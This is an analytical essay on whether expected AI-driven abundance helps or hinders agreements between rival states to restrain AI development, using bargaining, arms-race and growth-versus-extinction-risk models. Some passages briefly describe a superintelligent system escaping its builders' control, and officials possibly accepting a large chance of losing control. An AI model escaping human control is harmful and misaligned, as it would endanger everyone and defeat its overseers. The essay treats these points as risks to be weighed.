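When the two sides end up in a standoff, its average length in the model is the present value of getting the better terms divided by the two sides' combined yearly loss from waiting. In Fearon's example, states that discount the future by 10% a year have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year. Under the formula, their average delay is one year, and it would be five years if they discounted the future by only 2% a year.

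Fearon doesn't discuss growth, but his formula suggests how expected abundance might affect talks about AI. If better terms became ten times as valuable while waiting did no more harm than before, the average delay in his example would rise from one year to ten. That could happen if the wealth was still some way off and the lack of an agreement did little harm in the meantime. If waiting also became ten times as harmful, perhaps because every year without safety rules put the wealth at risk, the delay would stay at one year.

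The model predicts long standoffs in only some cases. It also has outcomes in which one side gives in at once. Allowing more than two possible deals might speed up agreement, although Fearon says bargaining theory gives no clear answer on this.

Fearon's main example is the arms race of the early Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union both expected to deal with each other for a long time, and according to the usual theory this should have helped them cooperate. They failed to partly because the Soviets refused inspections on their territory, and the Truman and Eisenhower administrations argued that no agreement could be enforced without them. But Fearon thinks the terms were a larger obstacle than enforcement. In a memo of June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not "indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He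 concluded that the United States should not give up the bargaining power this gave it for little in return.

Dulles was holding out because he expected the other side to run short of money first. Fearon also reports that Dulles supported Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal for mutual aerial inspection mainly to deflect public pressure for arms control. When satellites later made it possible to count missiles, enforcement became less of a problem, and negotiators argued mostly about which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

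Trade talks show a similar pattern. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only when the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire and waiting could no longer bring better terms.

The Dulles memo is good evidence that an important official reasoned as the model predicts. The evidence that a long view of the future caused the standoff is weaker. Fearon had no direct measure of how much leaders valued the future, and he calls his assessment preliminary. Still, a government that expects AI to widen its economic lead would have the same reason as Dulles to delay an agreement, because it could expect better terms later.

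### A model of the race to AGI

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, uses game theory to model two countries that each choose between a cautious and an accelerated path to AGI. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country causes both a loss of *c*, which represents dangers such as war, misuse or loss of control.

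If the rival is cautious, accelerating adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to a country's expected payoff and subtracts *c*. When the gain is larger than *c*, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. When *c* is larger, each country does best by matching the other's choice, so it would hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

The gain from accelerating depends on the difference between *A* and *B*, not their total. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 60, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 10. The gain is 0.2 × 40, or 8, which is less than *c*, so mutual caution can last. If AI is twice as valuable to both countries, the gain rises to 16 and they race. If it instead adds 100 to each country's payoff, the gain stays at 8. Expected abundance therefore encourages a race only if it widens the gap between first and second place. The effect would be much weaker if the second country could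 soon copy or buy the technology.

Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation that their model treats the cost of acceleration as independent of the prize. A disaster might destroy the wealth itself. With the payoffs above, accelerating against a cautious rival is worthwhile only if the chance that it leaves both countries with nothing is below about 9%. Doubling both payoffs doesn't change this threshold, because the potential loss doubles as well.

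In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until one of them reaches AGI, and they earn smaller returns from ordinary AI along the way. Mutual caution is harder to sustain in this version when the countries believe AGI is close. Suppose AI is twice as valuable as in the first example, so that the gain from accelerating exceeds the cost by 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual caution can still last as long as it earns a country at least 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 6 more.

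A longer wait helps cooperation in this model but leads to conflict in McBride and Skaperdas's. The results differ because countries here earn returns from caution while they wait and the prize for winning comes only at the end, whereas McBride and Skaperdas give the winner every later prize. Expected wealth therefore supports restraint if governments think they will earn much of it from gradual, shared progress, and undermines restraint if they think most of the wealth will go to whoever finishes first.

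Rendall and colleagues also think the huge potential benefits of AGI will tempt some developers to gamble on safety, because building it without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. They add that fear of a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage could lead even responsible governments to cut corners. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control to avoid falling behind.

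It is less clear that governments already behave this way. Rendall and colleagues see little sign in public that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they find less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. The United States, meanwhile, has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If high expectations were enough to cause an all-out race, a government that held them would be unlikely to let its main rival buy such chips. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

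### Could anyone win such a race?

Rendall and colleagues cite *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), an essay by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, which argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence make it self-defeating. The usual reason for racing is the hope of a decisive strategic advantage, but the prospect of a rival gaining that advantage gives the country that is behind a reason to attack first. A system powerful enough to overcome a nuclear-armed state might also escape its builders' control, and a race leaves them less time to prevent this. Even if they kept control, a monopoly on such a system could help someone become a dictator at home.

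Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose forecast of 30% annual growth is among the highest, answers part of this by arguing that the United States should build a lead and then use some of it to slow down and make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan requires China to stay passive while the United States pulls ahead, and that the United States would then have to either pressure China into accepting its safety rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses.

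In the worked example, suppose that fighting, or racing for dominance, brings some chance that nobody gets the future output. With tenfold growth, risk-neutral states no longer gain by fighting if that chance is above about 16%. If it is 20% or more, settling is better however large the future output is, because each extra unit of expected wealth adds at least as much to the value of settling as to the value of fighting.

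But this will affect a government's decision only if the government believes in the dangers as well as the prize. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence of it. Such doubts make a preventive attack less likely, but they also lead governments to underestimate the risk of losing control. A government that expected AI to bring enormous economic growth but didn't take superintelligence seriously would see a reason to hurry and little reason to be careful.

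In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a country whose rival is already racing should race too, however large *c* is, because the rival's acceleration already exposes both to the full risk. The case for restraint therefore depends on whether each country can check what the other is doing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two racing countries created more danger than one. With the payoffs used above, a country facing a racing rival gains 8 by racing as well, so it would do better to hold back if joining the race added more than 8 to the shared cost.

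## The view that states compete for things abundance does not supply

Two states can both become a thousand times richer, but only one can be stronger than the other. Drexler's case for sharing and the models of fighting over a growing prize treat what states want as wealth, which AI could multiply. If rivals mainly want things that growth cannot multiply, such as dominance, much of their conflict would remain even if the forecasts of abundance came true.

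The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues in *The Mirage of Abundance* (2026) that AI cannot end scarcity. He focuses on goods whose supply is hard or impossible to increase, such as pristine nature, urban housing, attractive jobs and high status. The economist Fred Hirsch named these *positional goods* in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976).

The argument applies to states only if some of what they want stays scarce however much AI produces, and if they still want it after they become rich.

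### Goods that growth cannot multiply

Hirsch never clearly defined "positional good". Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, takes it to mean a scarce good whose supply can't be increased, or can barely be increased, without a loss of quality, at least for some time. The limit can be physical, as with coastline or paintings by old masters. It can also be social. A status symbol stops conferring status once everyone has one, and Hirsch thought leadership was less enjoyable when shared. The purest cases are rank and dominance, which one party can have only if others have less.

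Other goods belong to what Hirsch called the material economy, where technology keeps raising output per worker. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) makes a similar distinction. In its account, AI would greatly increase output, but factors of production that nobody can reproduce would become bottlenecks, and scarcity in the economic sense would remain.

Hirsch thought growth itself pushed people to compete for positional goods, such as suburban homes, top jobs and status symbols, once they had enough food, clothing and shelter. People cared less about who got what while growth was making everyone better off, and Hirsch feared that "Hobbesian strife" would return when it no longer could. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a similar shift under advanced AI, with people seeking status as machines meet more of their needs.

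Governments may follow the same pattern. The economists Fiorito and Vatiero list power, status and prestige as positional goods, and all three matter in diplomacy. For instance, only five countries can veto UN Security Council decisions, and each veto would be worth less if every country had one. Tyssedal points out that people also compete for access to the sea because they want to use it, whether or not they care about status. A country might likewise want to control a strait because its trade passes through it.

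The first premise is easy to overstate, however. Timothy B. Lee argues in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016) that Hirsch's definition of positional goods is far too broad. Hirsch counted college education as positional, but Lee doubts that it is, even though Harvard and Yale have a limited number of places. Much of what states have fought over may also have substitutes. If AI led to cheap synthetic fuel, oilfields would be less worth fighting for, though military dominance has no such substitute.

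Competition for positional goods also gives rivals a reason to cooperate, because much of the effort is wasted. Tyssedal imagines ten people competing for three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If everyone studied less but the ranking stayed the same, the same three would get the jobs. Similarly, two states that each spend 10% of their output on a race for first place could both cut this to 5% without changing their chances of winning. An agreement to limit spending could save them that money, whereas benefit sharing would not change the contest for first place. But if the race costs a fixed amount, the saving matters less to states that expect to be very rich.

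### Why a state might refuse to become richer

In the 1980s and 1990s, political scientists debated whether a state would reject a profitable deal because its rival would profit more. Liberal institutionalists argued that international institutions could help states cooperate even with no world government to protect them. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, replied that the institutionalists had misunderstood why the lack of a world government makes states wary. He argued that states fear being cheated but also care about *relative gains*, meaning what they gain compared with their rival. A deal can therefore fail even if both sides would keep it.

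Grieco expressed this as U = V − k(W − V), where V is a state's own gain, W is its rival's gain and k is how much the state minds the difference. Suppose a deal would raise one state's output by 9 units and its rival's by 29. If k is 0.5, the first state values the deal at 9 − 0.5 × 20, or −1, and refuses. If both gains were a hundred times larger, the value would be −100 and the state would still refuse. When k is 0.5, a state rejects any deal that gives its rival more than three times its own gain.

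The formula assumes that states dislike falling behind but doesn't explain why. Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, derives the concern from the states' circumstances. In his model, states care only about their own gains, but a rival that gains more now may be able to use force against them later. Cooperation fails when using force would do the attacker little enough harm to be worthwhile, because a relative loss now can then become an absolute loss later. If force would harm the attacker too much, states can ignore the difference in gains and cooperate.

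In an invented example, states A and B each produce 100 units today. A deal on AI would raise A's output to 1,000 and B's to 3,000. Without the deal, both would reach 400. Either state can later attack, and the winner takes whatever output survives. Each state's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its output, so B's threefold lead under the deal would give it a 90% chance.

| Share of output that a war destroys | B's output if it keeps the peace | B's average output if it attacks | A's average output with the deal | A's output without it | A's choice |
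|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000 | 3,240 | 360 | 400 | Refuse |
| 20% | 3,000 | 2,880 | 1,000 | 400 | Accept |

If war would destroy little output, A turns down tenfold growth and settles for fourfold growth, although it has no interest in B's wealth for its own sake. A would accept the tenfold deal if war would destroy more than about 17% of output. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) describes a related view, that the risk of war depends on how far the division of benefits differs from the distribution of power. Under the tenfold deal, B would have 75% of the output but a 90% chance of winning a war.

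A might still accept the deal if it could give B enough to prevent a war. War would destroy 400 units. If the two states avoided it and split that saving equally, A would end up with 560 units, more than it would have without the deal, though it would have to make the transfer to B under threat.

A larger prize also helps cooperation if it depends on the deal. With the same shares and a 10% loss from war, A should accept once the deal brings total output above about 4,440 units, if it cares only about its average outcome. But if A is cautious, with logarithmic utility, and losing a war would leave it with 10 units, the deal would have to multiply the two states' present output by more than 500 trillion. Caution favours sharing in Drexler's argument, but here it would make A refuse a deal that left it exposed to attack. If B were equally cautious, though, it would attack only if its chance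 of winning were above about 97%, so A's refusal makes sense only if it thinks B is less cautious than itself.

Duncan Snidal (1991) shows in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that relative gains also matter less when more than two states compete. Suppose a deal gives A 5 units and B 10, while a third state, C, gets nothing. A falls 5 units behind B but moves 5 ahead of C. If A worries about both rivals equally, the two effects cancel out, and it accepts the deal because it gains 5 units itself. Whether this applies to AI depends on how far the United States and China are ahead of everyone else. If each has only the other to fear, the two-state case applies, and Snidal agrees that relative gains impede cooperation in that case.

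When states divide something fixed, more for one means less for the other, so the distinction between absolute and relative gains loses much of its meaning. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives the example of a dispute in which China kept what it already held and India got less than it wanted. Any goodwill that followed did not change that tradeoff.

### How fast growth widens a lead

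At ordinary growth rates, a large gap between two countries' economies takes generations to open. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 1.5%, the first will be about 2.8 times as large after seventy years. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a gap could widen much faster, even between countries on the same growth path.

In their toy example, the growth rate keeps rising, and an economy's output at time *t* is e^(*t*²). If one country is one period ahead of another, the ratio of its output to the other's is e^(2*t* + 1), which increases with time.

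| Periods elapsed | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's output as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 55 | 2.7 | 20 |
| 2 | 8,100 | 55 | 148 |

The follower becomes 55 times richer in two periods, yet its output falls from 37% of the leader's to less than 1%. It is never more than one period behind. With steady exponential growth, the same one-period lead would keep the leader's output at 2.7 times the follower's, so the ratio rises only because growth accelerates. If growth later levelled off at a physical limit, the follower would reach the same level one period after the leader.

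MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a country with a temporary lead could use it to secure minerals, sites for power generation or resources in space before others could. They compare this to Russia, which grew from a modest tsardom in the mid-1500s into an empire with 50 times as much territory by 1900, partly through better military technology. Modern Russia is still powerful largely because of that land. A country that claimed most of the solar system's resources could similarly dominate the others without attacking them or making them poorer.

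A very wide gap might make war less likely. By the rule used for A and B, a state with 20 times its rival's output would attack only if war destroyed less than about 4.5% of the total, because it would already have 95% of it. But the stronger state might be able to get its way without attacking, and the weaker state would have to trust it.

### Would plenty make rules unnecessary?

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argued that people need rules of property only because things are scarce. If nature gave everyone all they could want, dividing goods into mine and yours would be pointless, just as nobody divides up the air. John Rawls made a similar point in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he described the *circumstances of justice*, the conditions under which people both need rules for sharing and can keep them. One of these is moderate scarcity, because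 cooperation is superfluous when there is plenty of everything and breaks down when conditions are too harsh.

AI might make some goods nearly as plentiful as Hume imagined, but probably not all of them. The legal scholar Mauritz Kop expects technology to end scarcity in more and more areas, though "not everywhere or for everybody", so in *Abundance and Equality* (2022) he still proposes a principle for distributing goods fairly. Hume's reasoning gives even less reason to drop rules about power, since power over others cannot be plentiful for everyone at once.

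Abundance can make harm easier to cause. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth, the planet would warm by about 25°C. Countries would then need a limit on energy use because energy was so abundant. An industrial base many times larger could also build many times more nuclear weapons. Expected abundance may therefore make safety rules and other agreements on restraint more urgent, and rules about who gets what less urgent.

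Rapid growth could remove another condition that Hume and Rawls mention, rough equality of power. Rawls assumed that people's powers are close enough that no one can dominate the rest. Hume imagined creatures that could reason but were too weak to resist humans or retaliate against them. He thought humans should treat these creatures gently but would not be bound by rules of justice towards them. Many philosophers reject Hume's moral conclusion, but it is plausible as a prediction about states. A country with 150 times its rival's output would have little selfish reason to accept limits on its own behaviour. If so, rivals have a better chance of agreeing on rules before such a gap opens.

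### Can rivals live with unequal power?

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler accepts that the desire for status can keep rivals' goals in conflict, but he thinks great wealth would soften the conflict because even those at the bottom would live well. He adds that some desires can be fully satisfied, and that information goods, such as software and medical discoveries, become more important as technology advances. Everyone can use these goods at once, so nobody has to compete for them.

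This is a reasonable answer where only prestige is at stake. Belgium doesn't try to match the armies of its much larger neighbours, because it doesn't expect them to invade. The answer is weaker for leaders who want to rule. According to Plutarch, Julius Caesar said he would rather be first in a poor Alpine village than second in Rome. Drexler concedes that the value some people place on power over others "remains problematic".

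His other reply is that strong defences could keep states secure despite unequal resources. He doesn't argue for this in the essay, but it addresses the problem in Powell's model. In the example above, A accepts the deal when the cost of war rises from 10% to 20% of output, and strong defences could cause such a rise.

Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that such security is easier to achieve when defending is easier than attacking, and when others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. These conditions ease the *security dilemma*, the problem that steps one state takes to protect itself tend to make others less safe. Nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike partly meet the first condition.

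AI could work against both conditions. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a swarm of drones currently costs much less to build and operate than to defend against. Military and civilian AI also overlap, as Vaynman and Volpe point out, which makes a rival's intentions hard to read. Even a purely defensive system can be threatening. A nuclear-armed state with an effective missile shield could strike first without fearing retaliation, so a rival might attack before the shield was finished. Drexler's secure world would therefore be hard to reach safely unless both sides acquired their defences at about the same time.

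## The view that promised gains make restraint look too costly

The more income, cures and years of life a government expects from AI, the more it expects to give up by joining a restraint agreement, even if it fears no rival. But the economics behind this argument also supports restraint, because people who are already rich tend to pay more for safety.

### The price of a year's delay

The case against delay is strongest when it concerns lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

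His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching now therefore lengthens the average life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. That is true for any *x* below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

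Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk of launching it. In each year of waiting, the average person has about a 1-in-40 chance of dying. Rearranging his formula shows that waiting is worthwhile only until the risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk.

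| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years |

Larger expected gains raise these limits only up to a point. If the risk falls by 10% a year, increasing life expectancy after the launch from 60 years to 1,400 raises the acceptable risk from 6% to 19%. Increasing it from 1,400 years to infinity adds less than one percentage point. Bostrom finds much the same for quality of life, because a better future increases both what people lose by waiting and what a failed launch would destroy.

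Bostrom supports some restraint. He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pausing for months or a few years while they test it. He worries that an international ban could become permanent or drive the work to the least cooperative states. But if the United States and China were closely matched, he thinks they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. His argument therefore counts much more against an early or open-ended agreement than against a short, late one. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead* (2026), still reads the paper as a case for acceleration, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

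The results also depend on Bostrom's choice to count only people alive today. He says the models don't by themselves support any particular policy. In 2003 he showed that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction.

### How much risk faster growth can justify

The economist Charles Jones sets growth against the risk of extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises growth in consumption from 2% to 10% a year for good, but has a probability *δ* of killing everyone when people first use it. Using it is worthwhile if (1 − *δ*) × *U*(AI) is greater than *U*(no AI), where *U* is the total value of present and future lives. The largest acceptable risk is therefore

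*δ** = 1 − *U*(no AI)/*U*(AI).

To use this formula, Jones needs to know how much people value being alive. Standard US estimates put a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. He therefore gives a year at today's living standards a value of 6, and death a value of 0. With relative risk aversion of 2, a year is worth 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's US average. Doubling consumption raises the value of a year from 6 to 6.5, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7.

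Jones gives each later year about 2% less weight than the one before, partly because some people will have died. This makes the future worth 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, the future's value would rise only to 350, and the largest acceptable risk only to 7.1%.

The table applies his formula to a range of growth forecasts. In the last column, AI also halves the death rate.

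| Growth with AI | Logarithmic utility | Index of 1.4 | Index of 2 | Index of 2, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 26% |
| 4.5% | 15% | 7% | 3% | 28% |
| 10% | 36% | 12% | 5% | 29% |
| 30% | 67% | 18% | 6% | 30% |
| Infinite wealth at once | any risk below 100% | 21% | 7% | 30% |

Under logarithmic utility, the extinction risk a person would accept depends heavily on the growth they expect. Someone who expects 30% growth would accept a two-in-three chance of extinction, while someone who expects 2.5% growth would accept a 3% chance. With an index of 2, which means extra wealth loses its value faster, people would be cautious under all the forecasts. Expected income therefore makes restraint look too costly mainly to people for whom extra wealth loses its value slowly. Jones (2025) suggests in a set of slides that entrepreneurs may be such people, and remarks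 that a fourth flat-screen television adds little for everyone else.

Estimates of the danger matter too. In another version of the model, people choose how many years to run an AI that produces 10% growth. If the AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year, they should run it for 40 years under logarithmic utility, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three total risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't start. Two governments with the same values and growth forecasts could therefore disagree about a pause if one thinks AI is twice as dangerous as the other does.

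### Why cures change the answer

Longer lives justify much more risk than higher incomes do. With an index of 2, even infinite wealth makes a year of life only a sixth more valuable, but a longer life adds whole years. In Jones's model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. By his formula, that would justify a 26% risk of extinction even if AI did nothing for growth.

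This result assumes that a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and they would accept less risk. The result also assumes that the cures depend on the dangerous system. Bostrom notes that an anti-ageing breakthrough from more limited AI could make it sensible to wait much longer for superintelligence. Members of a restraint agreement would therefore give up far less if it slowed the most powerful general systems but left medical AI alone.

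Jones compares using AI with never using it, whereas most restraint agreements would only delay it. With his figures and an index of 2, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points, or 0.6 if AI would also halve the death rate. Bostrom expects far longer lives, so in his model a one-year delay has to lower a 20% risk by about 2 points to be worthwhile. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Houlden (2024) added a pause option to Jones's model and, after correcting an error in his code, found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

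### Why richer people pay more for safety

If extra consumption quickly loses value as people get richer, they should become more careful. Jones argued this in *Life and Growth* (2016) and concluded that a rich society might do best to slow its growth or redirect research towards saving lives. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety" and finds it consistent with the rise in health spending.

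The formula for acceptable risk shows the same pattern. The next table again uses an index of 2 and an AI that raises growth to 10%.

| Consumption today, relative to the US average | Acceptable risk for faster growth | Acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 21% | 42% |
| The same | 5% | 29% |
| Four times | 1% | 26% |

Wealth makes people much less willing to gamble for more wealth, but only slightly less willing to gamble for longer lives. A rich country that still hoped AI would cure diseases would have good reason to keep developing it.

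*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models how this might affect danger over time. New technology makes society richer but more dangerous, and a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. While society is poor, the planner gives up nothing and the danger grows. Beyond a certain level of wealth, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the danger falls. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the index of relative risk aversion is above 1, as MacAskill and Moorhouse say it usually is.

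In one illustration, which starts in 1949, the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1% today and peaks around 2050. The chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because people would spend less time in the dangerous period. Faster growth could therefore make humanity safer overall. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the effect of speed is ambiguous if the danger comes from introducing a technology instead of living with it. The launch of a superintelligence could well be such a case.

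### Before the wealth arrives

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find that expecting faster growth can make a society more careful before it becomes any richer, because it has a better future to lose. Jones's model seems to imply the opposite, since higher expected growth justifies more risk. The results differ because Jones's society must take the risk to get the growth, while theirs gets the growth anyway. A government that thinks advanced AI is coming whatever it does therefore has reason to support safety standards, but one that thinks it must accept the danger to get the wealth has reason to resist a pause.

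Even when growth is coming anyway, expecting it raises what people would pay for safety much less than already having it does. In Jones's model with an index of 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% makes the future about 5% more valuable, so people would pay about 5% more today to avoid a small risk of extinction. If they were already four times as rich, they would pay more than four times as large a share of their income. People have to pay for safety out of what they have now, and expected wealth does not make that sacrifice any easier. Expecting longer lives as well as growth would raise what they would pay today by about 41%.

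Rich countries may already have enough reason to pay for caution, though. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. His baseline estimate is that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing a 1% risk of extinction from AI, even if it gives no weight to future generations. The estimate depends heavily on how well the spending works, which nobody knows. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that a typical person would want to spend heavily on safety, and in some cases would prefer not to develop AI that poses this risk at all.

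These models describe what a single decision-maker would do for everyone. In a comment quoted under Aschenbrenner's 2019 forum post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman says this leaves out most of the problem. A single decision-maker would spend nothing on nuclear weapons for use in war. Real states bear the full burden of their own caution but receive only part of the benefit. Shulman adds that fear of conquest can drive them to take global risks however rich they are.

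Jones's formula can show how much this fear might matter. Suppose a state with today's US living standards expects to lose 10% of its future welfare by holding back, because its rival might come to dominate it. With an index of 2, the largest risk it would accept for faster growth rises from 5% to 14%. For a state four times as rich, the limit rises from 1% to 11%, so fear of the rival removes most of the caution that wealth would have brought.

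Richer voters may also have too little time to change policy. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological progress of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The United States would have dropped the first atomic bomb three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and treaties and laws would have had to catch up at the usual speed of human negotiation. If AI produced wealth and danger at that pace, the most dangerous decisions could come before people had adjusted to being rich.

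### The post-growth objection

Some economists question the goal of growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* argues that advanced AI is more dangerous in an economy that pursues endless growth, because competition for profit rewards speed over safety. Developers might even train AI to pursue growth. The paper proposes aiming for enough instead of the maximum, and favouring AI tools over systems that act on their own. It also proposes capping resource use, because more efficient production often leads people to produce and consume more.

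Post-growth economists hold that once people have met their needs, extra income does little for their wellbeing, so a rich country would lose little by waiting. Jones doesn't reject growth, but his model also allows for extra income to lose value quickly. With a risk-aversion index of 3, the acceptable risk is at most about 2%. But neither point answers the argument about cures. The post-growth critique is also aimed at wealthy countries, while billions of people elsewhere still cannot meet their basic needs.

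The pursuit of growth probably doesn't explain most of the danger. The Soviet Union had no profit-seeking arms companies, yet it raced to build nuclear weapons. A country that gave up growth would still have to worry about rivals that kept pursuing it.

### When two states weigh the risk differently

If a launch anywhere endangers everyone, the least worried state can impose the risk on the rest. Suppose two states of equal wealth and size could each get 10% growth from an AI with a 10% chance of causing extinction. State A's index of 2 gives it a risk limit of 5%, so it wants to hold back. State B's index of 1.4 gives it a limit of 12%, so it wants to go ahead.

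State A could pay B not to launch its AI. By Jones's formula, A would permanently give up as much as 41% of its consumption to prevent the launch, and B would agree if its own consumption permanently rose by at least 32%. A deal is therefore possible, though no government is likely to offer that much. If B had logarithmic utility, it would want about eighteen times its present consumption, which A could not provide. A short delay would cost A far less than a permanent ban. A could also offer B a share of the future wealth from a safer AI, if B trusted the promise.

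Patience can make a state more or less cautious about AI, depending on whether it expects AI to extend lives. In Jones's example of infinite wealth with an index of 2, giving much more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 7% to 3%, because extinction destroys more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because the value of longer lives grows even more. Two patient governments could therefore disagree about a pause if only one expected AI to reduce the death rate.

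Some people also lose more than others by waiting. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose or less time to wait. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks than would make sense for humanity as a whole. An ageing leader might therefore oppose a delay that would benefit most of the country's younger citizens.

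A state that expects to share the danger of AI but none of the gains has no reason to accept any risk, so it is likely to support restraint. Promising it a share of the wealth gives it a reason to want AI sooner. Benefit sharing could therefore persuade a state not to race when it otherwise would, but weaken support for restraint among states that had no hope of winning the race.

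## Do wealth and growth make states more peaceful? The evidence

The four views depend on assumptions about how governments and people behave when they become richer, when a prize grows and when they expect growth. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions using records of wars, local booms and slumps, experiments and surveys. Most of these studies examine wealth that people already had rather than wealth they expected.

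### Rich neighbours and distant rivals

Western Europe's major powers fought each other for centuries, but they have been at peace with one another since 1945 while becoming several times richer. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that this fits a general pattern and offered three explanations. First, a modern economy runs on skills, finance and ideas that an invader can't easily seize, so buying from a neighbour is usually cheaper than conquering it. Second, countries with similar interests have less to fight about. Third, where capital can move freely, a government that makes threats scares off investors. Its willingness to lose that investment shows rivals that it is serious, which can help the two sides settle without fighting.

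Gartzke compared pairs of states between 1950 and 1992. He looked at *militarised disputes*, which include threats and shows of force as well as battles. Richer neighbours had fewer disputes. Wealth did not have the same effect on countries far apart, because it also pays for the ships and aircraft needed to fight at a distance. The United States and China don't share a border, so the finding about neighbours doesn't apply to them.

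*Prosperous Pacifists* tests whether development makes countries harder to conquer or less interested in conquering others, using data on territorial conflicts that separate the attacker from the target. It finds that the potential attacker's development matters. This reasoning might apply even to wealth a state only expects. A government that thinks automated factories will soon double its output every few years has little reason to fight for a neighbour's farmland. It might still fight for minerals, or over Taiwan, where companies make most of the world's advanced chips.

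Rich countries may also fight over different things than poor ones do. *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict* argues that free-market development moves countries away from bloody wars over territory and towards less deadly contests over policies and regimes. A contest over who controls the most powerful AI would be closer to a contest over policies and regimes, so development would not necessarily prevent it.

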